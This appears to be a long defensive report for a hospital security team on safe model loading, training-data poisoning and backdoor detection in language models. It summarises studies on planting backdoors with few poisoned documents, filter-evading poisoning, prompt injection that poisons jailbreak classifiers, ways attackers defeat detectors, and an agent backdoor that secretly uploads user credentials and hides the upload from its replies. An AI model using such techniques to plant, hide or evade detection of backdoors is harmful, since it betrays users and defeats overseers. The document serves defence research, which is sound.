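SafePickle's best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and cleared 96.9% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious files caught, of 90.01%, against 62.75% for the best existing scanner. But the comparison appears to favour SafePickle, because its published score matches the average of separate F1 scores for malicious and harmless files, whereas the scanners' scores count only the malicious class. SafePickle's detection rates fit a test set of 16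 malicious and 130 harmless files, with 14 malicious files caught and four false alarms, which gives a malicious-class F1 of about 82%. SafePickle would still be ahead on that measure, but the test set appears to be very small.

SafePickle did worse on unfamiliar files. When Ohayon and colleagues trained it on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall's, it caught 93.0% of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8% of the harmless ones. They report an F1 of 81.22%, though the listed rates work out to about 59%. PickleScan scored 86.79% on the same collection. SafePickle did catch all nine files that they rebuilt from Liu and colleagues' study, and it takes less than a millisecond per file. The code is proprietary, so others can't easily check the results. An attacker might also pad a file with harmless instructions to change the proportions, and Ohayon and colleagues leave testing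 this to future work.

### Loading in isolation

The remaining option is to assume that a file may run hostile code and load it where the code can do little harm, for instance on a virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or patient data. Isolation doesn't break any models or require a list. But it doesn't reveal whether a file is malicious, since hidden code can stay inactive when it detects a test machine. It also doesn't protect a production server if the team then loads the same file there.

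The table compares the options. Its counts and percentages all come from tests on PickleBall's collection, though the copy Ohayon and colleagues used differed by a few files.

| Defence | Malicious files stopped | Harmless files rejected | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Cannot call functions | None, if the publisher offers it | Architecture code comes separately |
| Weights-only loader | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 | Some libraries switch it off |
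| PickleBall | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 | Analysis for each library and update |
| ModelScan | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | Misses unlisted functions and unfamiliar packaging |
| SafePickle, trained on other files | 93.0% | 39.2% | Unpublished code; many false alarms |
| Isolation | None, but limits the damage | None | A separate machine and staff time |

The figures in ModelScan's row come from Kellas and colleagues, but Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in the same collection. The two teams presumably ran the tool or counted its warnings differently, so the hospital should test a scanner on models it already trusts before relying on published rates.

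### What the hospital should do

For the language model, the team can work through these steps and stop at the first one that gives it a usable file.

1. Look at the repository's file list and download only safetensors or GGUF weights, with the configuration and tokenizer. Set the loading program to refuse pickle, so that it cannot fall back on an old copy.
2. If only a pickle file exists, ask the publisher for a safetensors version or choose another model. A conversion by a stranger adds one more supplier to trust.
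3. If the team still needs this model, scan the file on a disposable virtual machine, isolated as above. Treat an error or an unsupported format like an alarm, and have someone investigate before going on. A clean result is not permission to load the file elsewhere.
4. On the same machine, load the file with the weights-only loader, after checking that the model's library has not disabled it. Export the weights to safetensors, copy out only that file, and delete the machine. Any hidden code that ran could have altered the weights, so the exported file still needs the hospital's security tests.
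5. If the loader refuses, find the blocked function in the library's source code and establish why the model needs it. Then allow that function alone, or use a PickleBall policy for the library, and return to step 4. If nobody can explain the function, reject the model.

Step 5 takes skill and time, and it is rarely worth the effort for alert triage, because most major language models are available in safetensors format.

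The traffic classifier needs a different approach because the hospital creates the file itself. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the traditional ways of saving models built with scikit-learn, a popular Python library for smaller models, use pickle or closely related formats. If the team used scikit-learn, the danger is that an intruder replaces the file between the training server and the machine that monitors the network. The team should sign the file after training and have the second machine verify the signature before loading it. If the classifier is a neural network, the team can avoid pickle by saving the weights as safetensors and keeping the architecture in its own code.

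## Limiting the harm of poisoned training data

Signature checks and safe loading do not protect against poisoned training data. Defenders can control, filter or rewrite the data before training, or limit how much any one example can change the model during training. How effective these measures must be depends on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, which is fewer than researchers had assumed.

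### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier experiments usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so size seemed to offer some protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, and they ran each setup three times.

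Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The goal was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

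The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, a share more than 20 times larger, but the effect was about the same.

The result also held for a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. If the hospital fine-tunes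 its language model on past alerts and analysts' decisions, one dishonest contractor could plausibly supply that many poisoned examples.

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but the rate is unpredictable. In the language-switching experiments, the attack's success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, and the speed varied with how the poisoned examples were distributed. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero. A small test of simulated safety training also worked well, but its examples taught the exact opposite of the backdoor (English answers to German questions). A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not write such examples.

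Producing gibberish is easy to teach a model and not very useful to a criminal. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. The study did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

### What later studies changed

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues ran that missing test on a more dangerous behaviour. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

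With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests that contained the trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures count a request as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command, so a single try would succeed less often. The trigger in these tests occurs naturally in some file paths. When the trigger was a rare string instead, the largest agent issued the command for only 10.5% of requests. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

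So clean post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor. But this attack poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoning 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, and report that the attack still sometimes succeeded against the largest agent. That is far from showing that a few hundred documents can plant a dependable backdoor in a finished agent.

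The number needed also varies with the task and the training settings. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make a 4-billion-parameter model call software tools secretly. The count again mattered more than the share, but no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. When Souly and colleagues lowered only the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. The hospital therefore shouldn't treat 250, or any other published number, as a safe limit.

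The damage from some kinds of poisoning depends on what share of the training data is poisoned. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied corruption that makes a model worse in general, with no trigger. They compared each poisoned model with a matching clean one and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. This increase was roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted values that varied with model size and training time. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces this kind of damage. It gives much less protection against a backdoor, probably because the trigger is so rare in clean data that clean examples hardly affect what the model learns about it.

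### Controlling and hashing the sources

A backdoor takes a certain number of poisoned examples, so the earliest defence is to limit how many an outsider can get into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that inserting them was easier than dataset publishers had assumed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) calls that paper's two methods "split-view" and "frontrunning" manipulation.

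In split-view poisoning, mentioned earlier, an attacker buys domains on a dataset's list of web addresses and replaces their content. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M for around $60. The dataset contains about 400 million captioned images, so that would be some 40,000 images.

Frontrunning works on sites that others copy at known times. The attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before a scheduled copy, which preserves the edit even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2023 study that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pre-training dataset. That share is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model.

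Hashing can stop split-view poisoning. The publisher stores a hash of each item next to its address, and anyone who downloads the item later discards it if its hash no longer matches. This also discards harmless data, because web pages change for innocent reasons too. Hashing does not stop frontrunning, since the poisoned text is already in the copy when the publisher computes the hash. Publishers can make frontrunning harder by copying pages at unpredictable times or by leaving out recent edits until moderators have had time to check them.

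The hospital can't apply any of this to the text its language model was pre-trained on, but it can control its own fine-tuning data. It should limit each contributor to a fixed number of examples instead of a percentage. A 1% limit on a 100,000-example dataset would still let one person supply 1,000 examples, far more than the 90 that were enough to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo. A limit of 50 would be safer, provided one person can't contribute under several names. Traffic records need different rules, set as part of designing the intrusion detector, because a single healthy device can produce thousands of connections a day.

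### Filtering out suspicious samples

The next step is to look for poison in the remaining data. A word-frequency filter removes samples containing words that appear unusually often compared with their frequency in a trusted dataset. A language model can read every sample and reject those that look malicious. Other filters convert each sample into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for outliers or suspicious clusters.

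These methods can work well on conventional attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a word-frequency filter and a language-model filter on a known backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick", and each filter removed every poisoned sample. Draganov and colleagues then built an attack that contains no odd words or harmful text.

Researchers instructed one language model, the teacher, to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to give short answers to a standard set of general questions. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every answer in which another language model, GPT-5.1-mini, detected any liking for it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity, with entries such as a temperature conversion. They fine-tuned other models, the students,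 on this data and asked each one 50 variations of "Name your favourite...". Models trained on clean data almost never named the target, but most of the poisoned ones often did. The attack worked even when the teacher and the student came from different companies.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 data-level defences, including a control that deletes 10% of the samples at random. None of the other ten stopped the attack consistently. The word-frequency and language-model filters caught under 6% of the poisoned samples, about the same rate at which they flagged clean ones. Giving the language-model filter a full description of the attack and its target hardly helped. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom in 56% of its answers, against 50% after random deletion. For Reagan, the figures were 64% and 80%. The researchers even trained a classifier on labelled examples of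 the poison, which no real defender would have, but it stopped the attack for only one of the four targets.

The language-model filter did so badly because the attackers had already cleaned the dataset with GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the defenders used to search it, and little was left to find. A real attacker can also run likely filters in advance and submit only what gets through, so this doesn't make the test unfair.

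However, the attack requires more control over the data than those Souly and colleagues studied. Nearly all the datasets in the main tests were 100% poisoned, and the strength of the effect depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. In one comparison, 2,000 poisoned samples mixed with 3,000 clean ones were as effective as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, both 40% poisoned. The attack therefore suits a dishonest supplier who sells the hospital a complete fine-tuning dataset better than an outsider who slips in a few documents. Mixing a purchased dataset with a large amount of trusted data should weaken it. The behaviour was also only a preference, although Draganov and colleagues did build a version that depends on a trigger, using 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean samples, and it survived both filtering and paraphrasing.

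In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response using less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The secret never appeared in the training data, so searching the data for a known malicious phrase would find nothing. Hu and colleagues found that documents describing the backdoor in ordinary prose worked better in most settings than imitation chat transcripts, so a filter that looks for planted conversations would miss the more effective version.

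### Rewriting every sample

A defender who can't tell which samples are poisoned can have a language model rewrite all of them, which may remove a trigger or a harmful answer.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) introduces an open-book version of benign rewriting. For each training sample, the system searches a trusted collection for the most similar harmless texts. It gives these to the rewriting model as examples of acceptable wording, along with the sample and a general safety instruction. Ordinary ("closed-book") rewriting omits the examples. Halloran and Bhatt prove that, in their mathematical model of the process, the open-book version is more likely to produce harmless text. The proof does not establish an upper limit on how often an attack can succeed.

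They tested the method on five known backdoor attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average attack success rates and the total time for rewriting, training and testing one of the models against one of the attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Open-book rewriting | Rewrites the data with harmless examples at hand | 30.7% | 6.5 |
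| Closed-book rewriting | Rewrites the data from an instruction alone | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| CROW | Changes the training procedure | 68.6% | 9.2 |
| CleanGen | Checks each token as the finished model writes | 49.0% | 33.7 |
| Quantization | Stores the finished weights with fewer bits | 71.5% | 4.7 |

Open-book rewriting had the lowest average attack success rate, at almost a third. The rate ranged from 16.5% for one of the Qwen models to 44.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, and an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly would probably get through against either model. CleanGen did slightly better on that Qwen model, at 14.7%, but it made the finished model nearly 100 times slower, which would slow the hospital's handling of every alert. Quantizing the hospital's language model removes very little of a backdoor, as the last row shows.

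Rewriting is weaker against attacks with no visible trigger. When Draganov and colleagues had a model paraphrase every answer in their poisoned datasets, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 60% of its answers, down from 80%, and Catholicism in 44%, down from 64%. They suspect that models share associations between a target and subtle patterns of wording, and that some of these patterns survive paraphrasing.

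The hospital would also have to check what else the rewriting changes. An alert may depend on an exact file name or network address, and the example becomes useless if the model alters it. The team could rewrite only the analysts' explanations and leave the log entries unchanged, but an attacker could then hide the trigger in a log entry. Rewriting would not help with the traffic classifier, which learns from numbers.

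### Training so that each sample has limited influence

Some defences change the training instead of cleaning the data. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) add a second, harmless backdoor. They plant four triggers of their own, each paired with a string of random words, in 4% of the training data. This is meant to make the model represent the attacker's trigger and theirs in a similar way. They then train the model further on 128 clean examples that a person can check by hand, rewarding normal answers to their own triggers and penalising the random words. If the triggers do share a representation, this further training also disables the attacker's trigger.

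In tests of the method, attackers poisoned 20% of the data to make models abusive when a trigger appeared. The method cut the attack's success rate against Llama2-7B from 83.5–96.3%, depending on the trigger, to below 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 examples left the success rate at 80% or more for three of the four triggers. On the newer Qwen3-8B, the method also reduced the share of normal instructions that the model followed correctly by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points. The result is purely empirical, so it gives no assurance that the method would work against a backdoor that the model represents differently.

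A defender can get a firmer guarantee by dividing the data among many models and having them vote. Suppose the hospital splits its training records into 1,000 groups and trains a small classifier, or sub-model, on each. Each sub-model votes on whether a new connection is malicious or harmless, and the majority decides. The team assigns each record to a group by a fixed rule based only on that record, such as its hash. It also makes the training repeatable, so the same group always produces the same sub-model.

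Now suppose an attacker inserts one record. It goes into one group and leaves the other 999 unchanged, so it can affect only one sub-model. At worst, that sub-model switches its vote from the winning answer to the losing one. The winner loses one vote and the loser gains one, so the gap between them shrinks by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the loser n₂, then after r insertions the gap is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r. The decision cannot change as long as this is above zero, that is, as long as

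r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

If the vote is 620 to 380, the gap is 240 and the guarantee covers 119 insertions, because the 120th could produce a tie. To cover 250 insertions, the hospital would need a gap of about 500, such as 750 votes to 250. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 covers only about 500 insertions.

This defence is certified, and its guarantee holds whatever the inserted records contain, even if nobody could recognise them as poison. But the guarantee applies to each decision separately, and a decision made by a close vote has almost no protection. Replacing an existing record can count as two changes, since removing the old version may affect one group and adding the new version another. The guarantee does not cover a supplier who controls the whole dataset, because that supplier can affect every group.

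Splitting the data this way reduces accuracy, because each sub-model is trained on only a thousandth of it. If the hospital has 900 examples of a rare kind of attack, about 41% of the groups will contain none of them, and the sub-models trained on those groups will probably vote "harmless". Using fewer groups makes the sub-models more accurate but weakens the guarantee.

An infected computer can also generate far more than 120 connections. The team could instead assign records to groups by device, so that all the records from one computer go into the same group. One infected computer then shifts the gap by at most two, however much traffic it sends. This works only if the computer can't make its traffic appear to come from other devices, and if no record's measurements depend on traffic elsewhere in the network. Under those conditions, the method suits the hospital's threat model, in which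 the criminals control one machine.

Partitioning is impractical for large language models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 1,000 sub-models would leave 260 million for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that could train a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth of the size of Souly and colleagues' largest. Such a model would be little use for reading alerts. Training 1,000 full-size models would need either 1,000 times as much data or many repetitions of each small share, and every answer would require running all of them. Voting on text is also awkward because two good answers rarely use the same words. If the models vote on one token at a time, a single close vote can change the rest of the answer.

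The hospital could fine-tune 1,000 copies of one pre-trained model on separate groups of examples and have each copy vote only on whether to escalate an alert. This would be expensive but possible. It would limit the influence of poisoned fine-tuning examples, but any backdoor in the original model would be in all 1,000 copies.

### When retraining brings in the poison

Defenders retrain their detectors because attackers change their methods. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) show in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker can exploit this retraining. They studied Rapid Response, a method for updating the classifiers that block jailbreak prompts. When a new jailbreak gets past the classifier, a language model writes several variations of it, which gives the developer more examples to train the classifier on. Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic uses this approach in some of its safeguards.

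An attacker can poison the data through the model that writes the variations. This model has to read the jailbreak, so the attacker can include a prompt injection that makes it write something else. The pipeline then labels that text "unsafe" and trains on it. In the experiments, the training set had 6,000 samples, half harmless conversations and half synthetic jailbreaks. Poisoning 1% of it took only 18 malicious submissions, because each one produced about three training samples.

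That was enough to cause two kinds of damage, even though the attacker never touched the harmless samples or any of the labels. In the first, the classifier began to block harmless requests of a chosen type. It flagged 98% of professional law questions when those were the target and every multiple-choice question when those were, while requests of other types mostly still got through. In the second, the classifier learned to treat a chosen topic as a sign of safety, so adding that topic to a harmful request got it past the classifier up to 96% of the time.

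The poisoned classifiers had also reached at least 90% accuracy on a validation set, a sample held back from training to test them. That set came from the same pipeline as the training data, so high accuracy on it gave little reassurance.

Huang and colleagues tested two countermeasures. In the first, a language model inspected each submission before variations of it were generated. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions overall and 24.1% of the hardest type, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At the overall miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through, which is little obstacle if they can automate the process. The second countermeasure replaced the model that writes the variations with one trained to resist prompt injection. In the test on law questions, this cut the share of harmless requests that were blocked from 98% to zero. Both tests used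 fixed, handwritten injections, and Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do better.

Any defence in which a language model processes untrusted training data, including by rewriting samples, has a similar weakness. The hospital team would face this danger if it used its language model to turn confirmed attacks into extra training examples for either system. An analyst should read each original before the model expands it, and the team should limit how many examples can come from one incident. Before putting a retrained version into service, the team should compare it with the previous one on trusted records kept out of the retraining process, with the results broken down by department and type of traffic. This comparison would reveal a sudden rise in false alarms in one department, but not a hidden trigger, unless the trusted records happened to contain it.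 The team should therefore also keep the old version and the exact data used for each update, in case it has to go back.

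## Checking a finished model for backdoors and removing them

The hospital's controls on training data can't help if someone poisoned the language model before the hospital downloaded it. The team then has to look for a backdoor in the finished weights.

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in trained AI models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main ways to find a backdoor after training.

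### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters. Usually, a team collects reference models with the same architecture as the suspect model, some clean and some deliberately backdoored. For each one, it computes summary statistics, such as how large the weights in each layer are and how strongly the layer amplifies its inputs. It then trains a simple classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the suspect model. The check is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model.

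Reese and colleagues found that these methods work best on small models with a good reference set, because a backdoor's effect on the statistics of a large model can be too small to notice. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a similar decline in detectors for small add-on sets of weights. Their ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. One such detector needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned examples for every base model. The hospital could train that many copies of its small traffic classifier, but not of its language model.

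### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a feared behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. For the traffic classifier, the team would take a batch of connections that it correctly labels malicious and look for one small change that makes it label them all harmless. The search usually follows gradients, which show how the output responds to a slight change in each input value. If a tiny change works on nearly every connection, the classifier may have a backdoor.

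The search for a trigger can also raise a false alarm on a clean model. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) notes that on image classifiers the search often finds adversarial noise, which works as an evasion attack even when nobody has planted a backdoor. An attacker could exploit either a backdoor or the model's vulnerability to such noise, so the hospital should fix both.

Language models are harder to search for triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and gradients are only a rough guide because one token can't gradually turn into another. According to Khilar, gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, recovered only about 16% of what they were looking for, roughly as much as a method that sampled sentences at random. Reese and colleagues still call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive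 rounds, especially as the models grew, though it needs far more computation than weight analysis.

### What TrojAI learned about detectors

Research teams submitted their detectors to TrojAI as software containers, and evaluators scored them by ROC-AUC on hidden sets of models. Because the models were hidden, the teams could not tune their detectors to them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that some of the clean models had also been trained on examples containing the trigger, but with correct labels. A detector that responded only to signs of a familiar trigger would have wrongly flagged those models.

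Good results in one setting often did not carry over to another. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work on image recognition often fail on language, and that adapting them took the teams significant work. A detector can also overfit to a single round by learning how the organisers trained their poisoned models instead of what backdoors have in common. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a study of more than 30,000 models, reports that detectors that need no clean data failed on most pre-trained models, although they had performed well in earlier tests.

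TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, shortcuts that a model learns without any attacker. For example, a classifier whose training images always show cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut like a planted trigger, so a detector that reports one has found a real flaw but not evidence of sabotage. Language models also have many harmless conditional behaviours. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:". The mechanism resembles that of a backdoor, and the post concludes that defenders have to know which behaviour they fear or they will get many false positives.

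### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found a way to avoid most of the search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they observed that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and that some prompts make the models repeat those examples, including the trigger. Their scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each next token.
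2. It looks for strings that recur in the output and keeps the largest group of related ones.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It tries those ten on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

Step 3 ranks candidates by a weighted sum, L = γL₁ + δL₂ + ζL₃, where a lower value is more suspicious. L₁ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is often low for a trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the other text. L₂ is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which falls when one answer becomes nearly certain. L₃ measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer when the candidate is placed before the question.

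Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had made. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these (87.8%). In the five it missed, either step 2 failed to isolate the trigger or step 3 ranked it below the top ten. The other six models wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

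The scanner works without the trigger or a reference model, but it needs a way to measure a change in behaviour. For the coding models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a tool that looks for security flaws in code. The hospital would have to supply its own measure, such as whether a candidate trigger makes the model dismiss a real alert.

A partial trigger is often enough to expose a backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly studied fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated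 it. The sampling was simpler than the scanner's, but the result suggests that models leak topic triggers much less than fixed phrases. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a larger defence.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Zero false alarms among 13 clean models sounds perfect, but it is a small test. If the scanner's true false-positive rate is p and the 13 results are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm is (1 − p)¹³. With p at 20%, that chance is still 5.5%. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it falls to 5%:

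p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.206.

So the test does not rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, a hospital that scanned five clean models would have a 68% chance of at least one false alarm.

When a larger test produces no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean models tested. *EntropyScan* (2026) reports no false alarms among 96 clean models for its detector, which scans models that process both images and text. This lowers the limit to about 3.1%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 clean models with no false alarms. The calculation also assumes that the clean models in the test resemble the ones the hospital will scan. Backdoored models are probably rare, so even a false-alarm rate of a few percent could make most alarms false.

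### A larger test with ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, these models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or respond negatively, in general or about one person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

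In the simplest method, which did best, Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often each produced the feared behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger, but found strings that worked as general jailbreaks.

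Hughes and colleagues included the planted trigger in the look-up's list of candidates, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have. A defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. The look-up also worked poorly when a backdoor fired unreliably or the model was easy to manipulate even without the trigger. In one 4-billion-parameter model, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. In another test of the same base model, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of random tokens also made the model label dangerous messages as safe. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious, and the hospital shouldn't use it whatever the cause.

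To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much small input changes alter the weights' influence on the relevant behaviour, such as refusal. Planted triggers weakened this effect more than most jailbreaks did, and a cut-off on the measure removed most false candidates. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the value needs testing on new models.

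Some triggers are concepts instead of words. One model learned its backdoor from various phrases for Joe Biden, and phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama then set it off up to 97% of the time. This helps a defender, who can set off the backdoor without guessing the exact trigger. The backdoor about one person is harder to find because its only trigger is the subject of the conversation, and a search would miss it unless someone already suspected that name.

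### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on them. To build one, a team records activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and finds the direction that best separates the sets. It then scores new inputs by how far their activations lie in that direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes by MacDiarmid and colleagues that recognised triggered behaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The prompts used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

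However, a probe assesses inputs rather than the model itself. It could warn the hospital when an alert containing the trigger arrives, but it gives no warning in a test that doesn't include the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues add that building a probe requires a hypothesis about the behaviour.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the activations of a 360-million-parameter model before and after poisoning. The method breaks the difference into thousands of features, and the best feature responded only to triggered inputs (a precision of 1.0). It caught 25% of them, which was the maximum possible because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 samples (125), and 500 samples contained the trigger. The more serious problem is that Kumar picked the best feature using trigger labels, which a real defender doesn't have.

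### Comparing a model with its base

When someone has fine-tuned a public model, a defender can compare it with the original to see what changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several ways to do this on five types of backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the directions in which the difference has the strongest effect, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, a good list would have "whale" near the top.

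In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the hidden behaviour was among the ten highest-ranked words. This score is meant for comparing methods, because a real auditor would have to recognise the suspicious word without knowing it in advance. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and comparison with these models showed that two apparent detections were false. In one, the method also ranked the trigger highly in the control model, which had no backdoor although its training data contained the trigger.

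An attacker can hide a backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs by penalising the model during fine-tuning for any change on clean inputs, but this hardly affects methods that compare weights. Rearranging the model's internal units defeats weight comparison without changing what the model does, but the activation and output methods still work. No single method resisted both techniques, so an auditor should use at least one method that compares weights and one that compares activations or outputs.

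Khilar's method looks for the trigger itself by measuring how strongly the weight changes respond to each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is almost useless, because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model. With this comparison, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, all in small models. But when an attacker also trained the model to minimise Khilar's statistic, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

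The hospital could use these comparisons on its own fine-tuned model, or on a stranger's fine-tune of a well-known model. The comparisons can't show whether the original base model has a backdoor, and they would be harder to interpret after quantization.

### Watching what an agent does

If the model can use tools, the team can also check its actions. *SilentCall* describes agents that work normally until the date in their instructions reaches 2026, then add a command that uploads the user's credentials. The backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the standard test none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload.

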